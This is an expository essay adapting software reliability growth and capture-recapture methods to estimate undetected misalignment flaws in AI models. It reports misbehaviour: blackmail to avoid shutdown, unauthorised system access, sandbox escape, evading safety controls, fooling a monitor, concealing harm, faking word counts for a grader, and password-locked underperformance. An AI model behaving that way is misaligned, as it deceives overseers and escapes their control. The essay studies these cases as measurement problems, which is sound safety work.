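# Software Reliability Growth and Residual-Defect Estimation as Models for Iterative Alignment Fixes

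## Counting flaws that nobody has reported

Software reliability engineering studies how often programs fail and how that frequency changes as programmers repair them. One branch, residual-defect estimation, uses the record of defects that testers have found in a program to estimate how many they have missed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls the wider activity fault forecasting, which means estimating how many faults a system has now, how often they will show up and what their consequences are likely to be.

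Companies that develop AI models face a similar decision. When their researchers find that a model is disposed to act against their intentions, which the field calls misalignment, they train the model to stop and test it again. After several such corrections, they have a list of the problems they found, but the safety of the release depends on the ones they missed. Software engineers have statistical tools that use the defects already found to estimate how many remain undiscovered, and a long record of how well those tools work. Whether the tools carry over to AI models depends on how closely correcting a model resembles fixing software.

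### Two repair loops

A defect, also called a fault or bug, is a flaw that a programmer's mistake leaves in a program. When the program runs the defective part, it may do something it should not, which is called a failure. One defect can cause many failures.

ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) sets out an order of work for trainee software testers. A tester runs the program and observes a failure. Someone then reproduces the failure, traces it to the defect and corrects the code. The tester repeats the original test to confirm that the failure is gone, and may run other tests to check that the correction has not broken something else. The team releases the new version and the process starts again. Reviewers can also find some defects by reading the code, without running it.

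Some defects cause a failure whenever the program executes them, others do so only in particular circumstances, and a few never do. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error. A program can therefore pass every test and still contain defects. ISTQB's first testing principle is that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

Probability applies to software failures because their timing is uncertain, even though a program that fails on some input will, in principle, fail on that input every time until somebody removes the defect. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, attribute the uncertainty to the inputs. Nobody knows for certain which inputs will arrive next, or which of the untried ones would trigger a failure.

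The loop for an AI model has the same outline. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. While training the Claude 4 family, Anthropic ran an alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour. Among other problems, it found that the model took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered several explanations and settled on a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had not covered situations where the model acts through software tools.

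They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar temptations, and tested it again. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over three test scenarios, fell from 22% to 15%. When they replaced the transcripts with ones in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

This loop differs from the software version in three ways that affect counting. A language model draws its answers partly at random, so the same prompt may produce misbehaviour on one run and none on the next. A result such as 22% has no counterpart for a program that either fails on an input or does not.

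The tracing step is also less precise. A programmer can usually point to the faulty lines, whereas Kutasov and colleagues inferred a cause from experiments with different training data. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it found no single root cause for the models' biased reasoning.

The retest is also less informative if the developers have trained on scenarios that resemble it. A programmer could make a failing test pass by adding a special case for its input, but colleagues who read the code would see the trick. Nobody can read a retrained model that way. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. They call such training risky because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to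 detect.

In this comparison, a flaw is one misaligned disposition, the counterpart of a software defect. A round is one cycle of looking for flaws, correcting those found and releasing a new version. Dividing misbehaviour into flaws is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic attributed four security incidents to two recurring dispositions, biased reasoning and recklessness, but another analyst might have counted one disposition or five. Software engineers have a milder form of this problem when a single mistake spreads over several files.

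### Counts and rates

A repair can greatly change the number of defects in a program while hardly changing how often it fails, or the reverse.

Suppose a program has eleven defects. One is on the sign-in screen, which users go through in every session, and it causes a failure in one session out of 100. The other ten are behind a menu that users open in one session out of 10,000, and each causes a failure on one opening in ten. Over 100,000 sessions, the sign-in defect causes about 1,000 failures. Users open the menu about ten times, so its ten defects together cause about ten failures. Fixing the sign-in defect would therefore remove about 99% of the failures, while fixing all ten menu defects would remove about 1%.

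Real programs can be this lopsided. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints Edward Adams's data on large IBM systems, which groups faults by the average time each would take to cause a failure. About a third of the faults were in the slowest class, where each fault would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. In the first of the nine products, 34.2% of the faults were in that class and 0.7% were in the fastest, where each fault would cause a failure about every 19 months. Multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate shows that the fastest 0.7% account for about 42% of the expected failures, and the slowest 34.2% for less than 1%.

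Testing also tends to find frequent faults first. Ian Sommerville's teaching note *Reliability growth models* (University of St Andrews, 2008) concludes that early repairs therefore improve reliability more than later ones. The faults that remain after long testing are mostly rare, but there may be many of them.

Failure rates depend on the user as well as the program. A program's operational profile is the frequency of each kind of input in real use. For an office whose staff open the neglected menu every morning, the ten defects behind it are the ones that matter. Littlewood therefore insists that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment, and warns that test results from one environment do not predict reliability in another. Littlewood and Strigini add that when few people use a function in office software, its bugs are hard to find and hardly worth the cost of fixing.

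That last argument is much less reassuring for AI models. A rare spreadsheet failure wastes somebody's afternoon, but a rare misaligned action by a capable model could do serious harm. Neither the count of flaws nor the rate of failures measures severity. Even a low rate can also produce many failures when a model is heavily used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company's monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. If the model produced a million completions a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly a hundred such events daily.

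### How developers find flaws

A detection channel is a way of finding flaws. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated audit that put the model through many simulated situations. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company, reviewed what it had done during training and analysed its internal workings. Outside organisations tested it as well.

Different channels caught different problems. Internal monitoring found the evasions of safety controls, and one of the outside testers saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Software teams mix their testers for the same reason. According to ISTQB, independent testers tend to recognise different kinds of defects than developers do, because their backgrounds and biases differ.

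The way operators build a channel can also make it miss a flaw entirely. Before the security incidents, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same dispositions, but its pre-release audits did not reveal anything so severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has since added such tests and found that newer models misbehave less often in them, though still at rates it considers concerning.

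One of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, would probably have missed the worst incident. The reasoning described the target as simulated, and the monitor relied on that description. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### The model's own account

Language models offer a channel that software does not have. A developer can ask the model what is wrong with it.

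OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and objectives that the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward scores the confession only for honesty, so admitting a failure does not lower the reward for the answer. In one example, the task was to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model attached false word counts to its sentences, apparently to satisfy the grader, and then stated in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

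This is close to what a programmer wants from a bug report: what the system should have done, what it did instead, and where the reporter is unsure. It is available immediately and takes little effort to get, and the reporter was present when the failure happened.

Averaged over tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. Estimating what goes unreported requires the share of misbehaviour that the confessions missed, which depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half the cases, the confessions missed about 9% of the misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, they missed 44%.

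In a confession of this kind, a model reports that a particular answer broke a particular instruction. Other researchers have tried to get models to report the flaw behind such failures, which would be more useful because it might reveal a disposition that has not yet affected the model's behavior. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. Afterwards, the models were more likely to confess hidden objectives when questioned, even when the prompt pressed them to conceal those objectives.

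In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained a set of models, each with one known behaviour. A group of 28 of these models answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then trained a single small add-on that makes such a model describe its own behaviour.

Some models give informative answers without being trained to confess. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers asked models to rate their own misalignment. Unmodified models averaged 0.04, while models misaligned by fine-tuning averaged 0.39 or 0.90, depending on the training data.

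In each of these experiments, the researchers had planted or provoked the misbehaviour, so they could check the model's statement against what they already knew. Outside the laboratory, developers see the model's admissions but have no independent list of flaws to compare them with. A model may fail to report a flaw because it is unable to or because it is disposed not to. OpenAI attributes almost all of its model's missed confessions to inability, saying that the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake.

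Anthropic found some sign of concealment when it questioned models about the security incidents. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect modest, but it points to a kind of flaw that ordinary software lacks. A disposition to conceal things makes a model less likely to reveal that disposition when questioned, whereas a defect in a spreadsheet does not affect whether a tester notices it.

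### Detection probability

Each flaw i in a model has a detection probability p_i, the chance that a given channel finds it in a given round. A flaw that constantly affects the model's behaviour may have a p_i near 1 in a behavioural test. A flaw that needs a rare trigger may have a p_i of 0.001 in the same test and a much higher one in an analysis of the model's internals. If p_i stays the same from round to round, the channel misses flaw i in all n rounds with probability (1 − p_i)^n.

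Suppose a model has twenty flaws and its developers rely on self-report alone. Twelve flaws are easy to report (p_i = 0.5), five are hard (p_i = 0.05), and three are unreportable (p_i = 0). If every correction removes the flaw completely and adds no other, the expected number of new finds is as follows.

| Round | Expected new finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 |

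About seven flaws remain on average, although the series makes the work look nearly finished. Roughly four of them could still surface in later rounds. The other three have p_i = 0 in this channel, so a model with only the first seventeen flaws would produce exactly the same table. No statistical analysis of this channel's data alone can distinguish the two models, but a second channel might. For example, an outside audit with a 0.2 probability of detecting each of the three per round would find about two of them in five rounds.

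The example assumes perfect repairs, but some software fixes introduce new defects. It also holds each p_i constant, though retraining may change it. The narrow training that Kutasov and colleagues warn against would lower p_i for the developers' tests without removing flaw i. AI researchers disagree about whether repeated correction leaves behind mainly the flaws that a model cannot or will not report.

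In practice, developers have a record of which channels found which flaws in which rounds. The question is whether software reliability methods can turn that record into a trustworthy estimate of how many flaws remain and how often they will cause failures. It is also unclear how far, if at all, such an estimate can account for flaws that self-report can never detect.

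## Reliability growth models: forecasting remaining defects from past failures

A reliability growth model is a formula for how a program's failures become less frequent as programmers find and fix its defects. Engineers choose a formula, fit it to the failures recorded so far and use it to forecast later failures. In some models, the cumulative number of defects found levels off at a total. Engineers subtract the defects already found from that total to estimate how many remain.

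Reliability growth models use only the failure record, either the times between failures or the number of failures in each period. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, classes them as black-box models because they ignore the program's internal structure. The developers of an AI model could compile a similar record of flaws, though they would have to decide what counts as one flaw.

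### Jelinski-Moranda: equal steps

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first of these models in 1972. They supposed that a program starts with N defects, that each defect causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers fix each one at its first failure without adding another. Before the i-th failure, i − 1 defects have gone, so the program's failure rate is

φ(N − i + 1).

Suppose a program starts with 100 defects (N) and each contributes 0.01 failures per hour (φ). At first the program fails about once an hour, and each fix lowers the failure rate by 0.01 per hour. After 64 fixes, 36 defects remain, the rate is 0.36 per hour and the average wait for the next failure is just under three hours. When only one defect remains, the average wait is 100 hours.

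Engineers don't know N or φ, so they usually estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed waiting times most probable. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, explain why this works badly for N. On a graph of the failure rate against the number of fixes, the model is a straight line that starts at Nφ and reaches zero after N fixes. The data lie towards the left of the graph, so they determine the starting height fairly well. But the line reaches zero far to the right of the data, so a small error in its slope causes a large error in N.

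They found both extremes in failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had collected. For one system, the estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures, because the waits between failures were not getting longer. For another, the estimate equalled the number of defects already found at every step from the 25th failure to the 38th. This implied that no defects remained, but the program failed again each time.

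Littlewood and Sofer proposed a Bayesian version, which spreads probability over many possible starting rates and step sizes instead of picking the single best pair. For the same stretch of failures, it gave an appreciable probability, but far from certainty, that no defects remained.

### Goel-Okumoto: a curve with a ceiling

In 1979 Goel and Okumoto replaced the steps with a smooth curve. They assumed that the expected number of failures in a short interval is proportional to the expected number of undetected defects. It follows that the expected number of defects found by time t is

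m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the eventual total and b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining defect. The actual number found varies around m(t) according to a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events.

The curve has the same shape as the average path of the Jelinski-Moranda model. Pai notes that the two models differ mainly in the meaning of the total, since N is a fixed number and a is an average. *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) shows that a single debugging history is not enough to determine which of the two models produced it.

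The definition of *a* also limits what the estimate can cover. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) defines *a* as the expected number of unique faults that indefinite testing would discover. However well the curve fits, *a* excludes defects that the tests can never trigger. If self-report is the only way to detect flaws, *a* likewise excludes flaws that the model cannot report.

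Suppose testers find 40 defects in the first period and 24 in the second, 64 in all. In this model, testers find the same share of the remaining defects each period, so the number found shrinks by a constant ratio, here 24/40 or 0.6. They should therefore find about 14 defects in the next period, then 9, then 5, and 36 across all future periods. Adding these to the 64 already found gives an estimated total, a, of 100.

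If the testers had found 28 defects in the second period instead, the ratio would be 0.7 and the estimated total would be about 133, with about 65 defects remaining. Finding four more defects raises the estimated remainder by 29 because the number found per period is falling more slowly.

If c₁ defects are found in the first period and c₂ in the second, an estimated c₂²/(c₁ − c₂) remain. This estimate is sensitive to error because its denominator is a small difference between two uncertain counts. In the table, c₁ is always 40.

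| Found in second period | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 24 | 64 | 100 | 36 |
| 28 | 68 | 133 | 65 |
| 32 | 72 | 200 | 128 |
| 36 | 76 | 400 | 324 |
| 40 | 80 | no finite value | no finite value |

Chance alone can move a result several rows. A Poisson count that averages 24 has a standard deviation of about 5, so a program whose true total is 100 could easily yield 28 defects in the second period. If the second-period count varies by one standard deviation either way, from 19 to 29, the estimated remainder goes from about 17 to about 76. Because the first count varies too, roughly one such program in 40 would yield at least as many defects in the second period as in the first, and the model would then give no finite total.

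A longer record narrows the range, but only late in testing. Littlewood and Sofer cite earlier work by Forman and Singpurwalla, who found that estimates of N become trustworthy only when testers have removed almost all the defects. They add that this is little help, since testers never know when they have reached that point.

### Musa-Okumoto: growth without a total

Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 starts from a different idea about repair. Each failure and fix lowers the failure rate by the same proportion, so early fixes gain more than later ones. If λ₀ is the starting rate and θ sets the size of the proportional drop, the expected number of failures by time t is

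m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1).

A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, so it gives no total from which to subtract the defects already found. If such a curve passes through 40 failures after one period and 64 after two, its initial rate is about 56 failures per period, and each failure lowers the rate by about 1.6%. The cumulative count reaches 81 after three periods, 142 after ten and 278 after a hundred.

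Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, classes this as an infinite failure model, meaning its expected number of failures grows without limit. This doesn't imply that a program contains infinitely many defects. Malaiya (2020), in *Software Reliability Growth*, calls the label "infinite-faults model" misleading, because engineers use the formula only while they have found fewer defects than the program started with, which is practically always the case. Within that range, the formula can forecast the next failures well, but it doesn't indicate how many defects will be found in total.

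### Littlewood: defects of different sizes

In *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (1981), Bev Littlewood challenged the assumption that all defects matter equally by proposing a model in which they contribute different amounts to the failure rate. The model therefore reproduces the pattern already described, in which early repairs improve reliability most.

In this model each defect's failure rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Averaging over those draws gives an expected number of finds of

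m(t) = N[1 − (β/(β + t))^α].

Here β sets the time scale, and a larger α makes the defects' failure rates more similar. When α is small, a few defects cause most of the failures and many others rarely cause any.

Unequal rates would also explain why the Jelinski-Moranda estimates of N tend to be too low. If the failure rate falls steeply at first and then flattens out, a straight line fitted to the early part reaches zero too soon. The best-fitting line should then start lower and become shallower as the record grows, and Littlewood and Sofer saw this in every one of Musa's data sets that they analysed.

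An older model puts the randomness in the repair instead. In *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, Littlewood and Verrall (1973) treat the failure rate after each fix as a random draw from a distribution. That distribution shifts towards lower rates as fixing proceeds, and shifts faster for a more skilled programmer. A fix therefore usually improves the program but may make it worse. The model contains no N, and engineers use it to forecast the time to the next failure rather than to estimate how many defects remain.

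### The same history with different remainders

Miller's 1985 report brings most of these models into one framework. Each defect i has its own failure rate λᵢ, and testing finds it by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λᵢt). Over one period, this is the detection probability pᵢ from the previous section. The models differ in their assumptions about the rates. In Jelinski-Moranda the rates are all equal, and in Littlewood's 1981 model they follow a gamma distribution. The Musa-Okumoto curve corresponds to infinitely many defects with ever smaller rates that add up to a finite sum.

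Littlewood's model also connects the other two, approaching Musa-Okumoto as α shrinks towards zero and Jelinski-Moranda as α and β grow together. Miller concludes that, because α can change smoothly, a limited failure record shows no sharp boundary between finite and infinite models.

The example of 40 and 64 defects shows how much this matters. Two counts cannot determine all three unknowns in the Littlewood model, so the table sets α to 1, which gives N = 160. All three curves pass exactly through both counts.

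| Model | Failure rate at end of period 2 (per period) | Found by end of period 3 | Found by end of period 10 | Remaining after period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 18.4 | 78 | 99 | 36 |
| Littlewood, α = 1 | 19.2 | 80 | 123 | 96 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 19.9 | 81 | 142 | no finite number |

The models give nearly the same estimate of how often the program fails now. Their forecasts for the third period are also close, at 14, 16 and 17 new defects, and random variation of about four either way would hide the difference. Their estimates of how many defects remain differ because they imply different numbers of defects so rare that they have hardly affected the failure record.

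Littlewood and Sofer argue from such results that if nobody can estimate the number of remaining defects well, the usefulness of that number is a purely academic question, and engineers might as well model the failure rate directly. That is reasonable for most software, but less so for AI models, where even a rare failure may be severe.

The example supports a lower bound on the number of remaining defects if each defect has a constant rate. When the rates differ, each period removes relatively more of the frequent defects and leaves a rarer set behind. Expected finds therefore cannot fall by a larger proportion from the second period to the third than from the first to the second. Equal rates give the fastest possible decline, so 36 is the smallest remainder consistent with expected finds of 40 and 24. Under these assumptions, the Goel-Okumoto figure is better read as a lower bound than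 as a best guess, and random variation in the counts makes even that bound uncertain.

The earlier example of a model with twenty flaws shows how far that floor can be below the true count. Self-report was expected to find 6.3 flaws in the first round and 3.2 in the second. From those figures, the Goel-Okumoto formula gives a total of about 13 flaws, with between three and four remaining, when in fact between ten and eleven remain. The estimate roughly covers the remaining easy flaws but misses most of the hard ones and all three unreportable ones.

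Two models can give different forecasts even when neither assumes a finite total number of failures. In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Miller (1988) simulated 100 time units of failures from a process that never improved, with a constant average of one failure every two units. A Musa-Okumoto curve fitted the record about as well as the constant rate did. For the next 100 units, the constant rate implies 50 failures and the Musa-Okumoto curve about 27. An engineer with only this record could not have told whether the repairs were helping.

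Sofer and Miller (1991), in *A Nonparametric Software-Reliability Growth Model*, argue that prediction from a single family of models cannot be justified. They instead fit a curve from the whole class that mixtures of constant-rate defects can produce, all of which fall and flatten in a particular regular way. They then calculate the highest and lowest possible continuations of the fitted curve. The width of the band between these continuations shows how much of an ordinary forecast comes from the choice of formula.

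### Shared assumptions

The basic models depend on similar conditions. Karanta lists stable use, independent failures, and immediate repair that introduces no new defects. The models also need constant search effort, so that a drop in the number of defects found means fewer remain, not that the testing changed.

Stable use means that the operational profile is the same during testing as in the period the engineers want to forecast. *Reliability Growth* (National Research Council, 2015) gives an example from defence equipment testing. Engineers test a system at low temperatures and fix the problems they find. If they then test it at high temperatures, its measured reliability may drop even though it now has fewer faults.

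A calendar week in which testers ran the program for two hours does not represent the same search effort as one in which they ran it for fifty, so Musa measured time by how long the processor had been running the program. Even then, testers may change their methods. In one of Malaiya's examples, testers recorded 27 failures in the first hour of processor time and one in the tenth, but then four in the eleventh and seven in the twelfth. By then they had seen 104 failures, more than the eventual total of 101 predicted by the fitted exponential model, which has the Goel-Okumoto form. Malaiya lists changes of test strategy, which cause such spikes, among the problems with these projections.

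Testers may also get better at their work. Yamada, Ohba and Osaki allowed for this in 1983 with an S-shaped curve, on which finds speed up before they slow down:

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)).

This curve can also pass through 40 and 64, but its total is only about 72, which leaves eight defects instead of 36. It can fall below the floor because it does not assume a constant search. If testers have been improving, finding fewer defects is stronger evidence that few are left. More data would help here, since the S-shaped curve forecasts only six or seven finds in the third period.

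Independence means that one failure does not make another more or less likely. Tian (2023), in *Reliability Models*, notes that this implies randomised testing, whereas real testing has a structure and a progression. Conditions that trigger a failure tend to persist, so Karanta expects failures to come in clusters. Defects can also affect one another. Miller's 1985 report describes experiments at NASA in which a program with two bugs sometimes failed more often than expected from their separate failure rates. In other programs, some defects stay hidden until programmers remove the defects that mask them.

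The last condition is that engineers know what each repair did. In the basic models, each failure leads immediately to a perfect fix. If repair takes time, the same defect may cause several more failures before it is fixed, and someone has to recognise these as duplicates rather than count them as new defects. Other models allow for repairs that fail or introduce new defects, but they have more unknowns to estimate from the same record.

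### Work since 2024

Recent papers still build on the classical models. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), on forecasting outages of machine-learning services, reviews eight of them and restates their usual conditions, including a finite number of defects and tests that resemble production. The TSARF paper starts from Goel-Okumoto and the S-shaped curve.

*Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) proposes estimating the total size of the remaining bugs rather than their number. Total size here means the number of inputs that would eventually run into those bugs.

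Another change is a stricter view of what a fitted curve can show. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, separates three claims: that a model is mathematically valid, that the fitted curve has a certain shape, and that the process behind the data has that shape. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next.

Huynh's opening example is a failure history from an IBM program. A curve fitted to the first 14 days bends upwards throughout, so failures were arriving faster and faster. Extended to 21 days, the same curve starts to level off at about day 14.6. No observation supports this slowdown, because it begins after the data end, yet an engineer looking at the longer plot would see the usual sign that defects are running out.

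Huynh also tested a procedure for inferring the number of such turning points in the underlying process from a failure history. In one group of 200 simulated histories, the procedure gave a single answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

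## Capture-recapture and seeding: estimating defects that reviewers missed

Reliability growth models use when defects were found and ignore who found them. If several people search the same program separately, the overlap between their lists of defects is also evidence of how many they missed. If the lists largely agree, the searchers have probably found most of the defects, but if the lists have little in common, many defects are probably missing from all of them.

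Capture-recapture methods estimate the total number of defects from this overlap. Biologists use them to estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then counting how many in a second catch carry marks. In software, each reviewer's search replaces a catch, and a defect on two lists counts as recaptured. Because all the reviewers examine the same version, the method needs no assumption about what repairs do.

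### Two reviewers

Suppose a document contains N defects and two reviewers read it. Reviewer A finds any given defect with probability p₁ and reviewer B with probability p₂, so on average they find Np₁ and Np₂ defects. If they work independently, both find a given defect with probability p₁p₂, and their lists share Np₁p₂ defects on average. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap leaves N:

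(Np₁ × Np₂) / (Np₁p₂) = N.

Putting the actual counts in place of these averages gives the estimate

N = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects that A and B found and m is the number they both found. Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Pollock (2002), in *Auxiliary variables in capture-recapture modelling*, reaches it by equating two proportions. The marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole population.

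If reviewer A finds 20 defects and reviewer B finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. This is because B found half of the defects on A's list, which suggests that B finds about half of all defects, so B's 15 are about half of the total. Together the reviewers found 25 different defects, so about five remain undiscovered.

The formula fails when the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero, and with small counts it tends to run high. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

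N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

For the same reviewers it gives 29.5, which leaves four to five defects undetected. If the reviewers had found no defects in common, it would give 335, which is finite but of little use.

Even when every assumption holds, chance affects the overlap. For a document with 30 defects and lists of 20 and 15, the overlap has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a value of 9 or 11 would be unremarkable.

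| Found by both | Known in all | Estimated total | Estimated remainder | Remainder with Chapman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 37.5 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 26 | 33.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 24 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 23 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

### Shared blind spots and specialists

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) examines whether software inspections meet the formula's conditions. The defect population must stay the same between searches, which is easy to arrange because the inspectors read the same document. All defects must also be equally easy to find, but they seldom are.

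Unequal detection probabilities do no harm by themselves. The bias appears when the two reviewers' probabilities vary together. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities and c is their covariance across defects, the expected overlap is N(p̄₁p̄₂ + c), and the formula gives about

N / (1 + c/(p̄₁p̄₂)).

The estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to find the same easy defects, which makes c positive, and too high when they specialise in different defects, which makes c negative.

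Suppose again that a document has 30 defects, of which reviewer A finds 20 on average and reviewer B finds 15. Suppose also that 20 of the defects are easy to find and 10 are hard. A finds each easy defect with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.2. For B, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. The reviewers' lists then overlap more than the formula assumes, even though the reviewers never confer.

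For the opposite case, suppose 20 defects are in calculations and 10 are in the user interface. Reviewer A finds each calculation defect with probability 0.9 and each interface defect with probability 0.2. For Reviewer B, an interface specialist, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The table shows what the formula gives when applied to the average counts.

| Reviewers | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated remainder | Actual remainder |
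|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defects equally easy | 10.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Same defects easy for both | 12.8 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Different specialities | 7.2 | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.2 |

The estimate of missed defects is lowest for the document with the most defects left. Reviewers who collaborate cause the same error, because sharing what they find also increases the overlap between their lists.

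Two lists cannot show which of these situations applies. They supply three counts: the defects that only A found, that only B found, and that both found. The model has three unknowns, N, p₁ and p₂, so it can fit these counts exactly, leaving no data to test independence. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates, explains that the total cannot be determined without an assumption that limits the dependence between lists.

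Detection channels for AI models could produce both errors at once. An audit and a monitor that look for different kinds of misbehaviour will find few of the same flaws, which raises the estimate. Flaws that are hard to see in every channel lower it. It is not obvious in advance whether the net estimate will be too high or too low.

The overlap also depends on which entries are judged to describe the same defect. In the NASA inspections that Briand and colleagues analysed, one defect could appear in several parts of a document, and inspectors could describe it in different words. Two people merged the duplicates before the analysis. With lists of 20 and 15, failing to match two of the ten shared defects would raise the estimate from 30 to 37.5. Matching entries is likely to be harder for flaws in AI models.

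### From wildlife to software inspection

In 1973 Basin proposed estimating the number of defects in a program from what two testers found, treating the first tester's defects as the marked animals. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), the method was first applied in 1992 to software inspections, in which people look for defects by reading. It was meant to help managers decide whether a document needed another inspection.

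That early work, by Eick and colleagues, used lists of defects that inspectors of software designs had made separately before they met. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates, but this is weak evidence because a defect that every inspector overlooked would affect neither the overlap between their lists nor their impressions.

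Software researchers adopted four models from biology. M₀ assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and all reviewers are equally good at finding them. Mₜ allows some reviewers to be better than others, Mₕ allows some defects to be harder to find than others, and Mₜₕ allows both. Briand and colleagues point out that even Mₜₕ cannot represent specialists, because in that model a better reviewer is better at finding every defect.

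Another way to handle unequal defects is to sort them into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. Vander Wiel and Votta found in simulations published in 1993 that this improved the estimates from Mₜ. In the example with 20 easy and 10 hard defects, applying the formula to each group's average counts would give exactly 20 and 10. But the two reviewers would have only 0.2 hard defects in common on average. In about four inspections out of five they would have none, so the formula would have no overlap to use for the hard defects, which matter most.

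### Estimators for unequal defects

Under Mₕ, an engineer needs only the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found (f₁), the number that exactly two found (f₂), and so on up to the number that all T reviewers found. The estimators differ in how they extrapolate from these counts to f₀, the number of defects that nobody found.

The jackknife estimator, which Burnham and Overton introduced for this problem in 1978, starts from the effect of leaving out one reviewer. The combined list of S defects then loses those that only this reviewer found, an average of f₁/T. If the shortfall in the list is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers, the estimated total is

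S + ((T − 1)/T) f₁.

More elaborate versions also use f₂, f₃ and higher counts. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations in software recommended the jackknife under Mₕ.

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, took a different approach and derived a lower bound. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give it in a form that allows for the number of searches:

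f₀ ≥ ((T − 1)/T) × f₁²/(2f₂).

The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the expected counts. The two sides are equal when all defects have the same detection probability. When the probabilities differ, the expected number of missed defects is larger than the right-hand side. The Goel-Okumoto remainder is a lower bound for a similar reason. With two equally skilled reviewers, Chao's formula gives the same result as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

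Another approach uses sample coverage, the share of the total detection probability that belongs to defects already found. Coverage is low when many of the finds are defects that were found only once. Dividing the number of distinct defects found by the coverage estimates the total if all defects are equally detectable, and the full method adds a correction for unequal detectability. Tsay and Chao (2001), in *Population size estimation for capture-recapture models with applications to epidemiological data*, interpret coverage as a measure of overlap among lists and propose an estimate of the total only when there is enough overlap.

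The methods can be compared on populations of known size. Biologists kept 135 wild rabbits in a four-acre enclosure and trapped them on 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. An estimate that assumed equal catchability gave 96. One version of the jackknife gave 159 and a refined version 142, while Chao's formula gave 134. There were 142 captures in all, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 43/142, or about 70%. Dividing the 76 rabbits caught by this coverage gives 109, before any allowance for unequal catchability.

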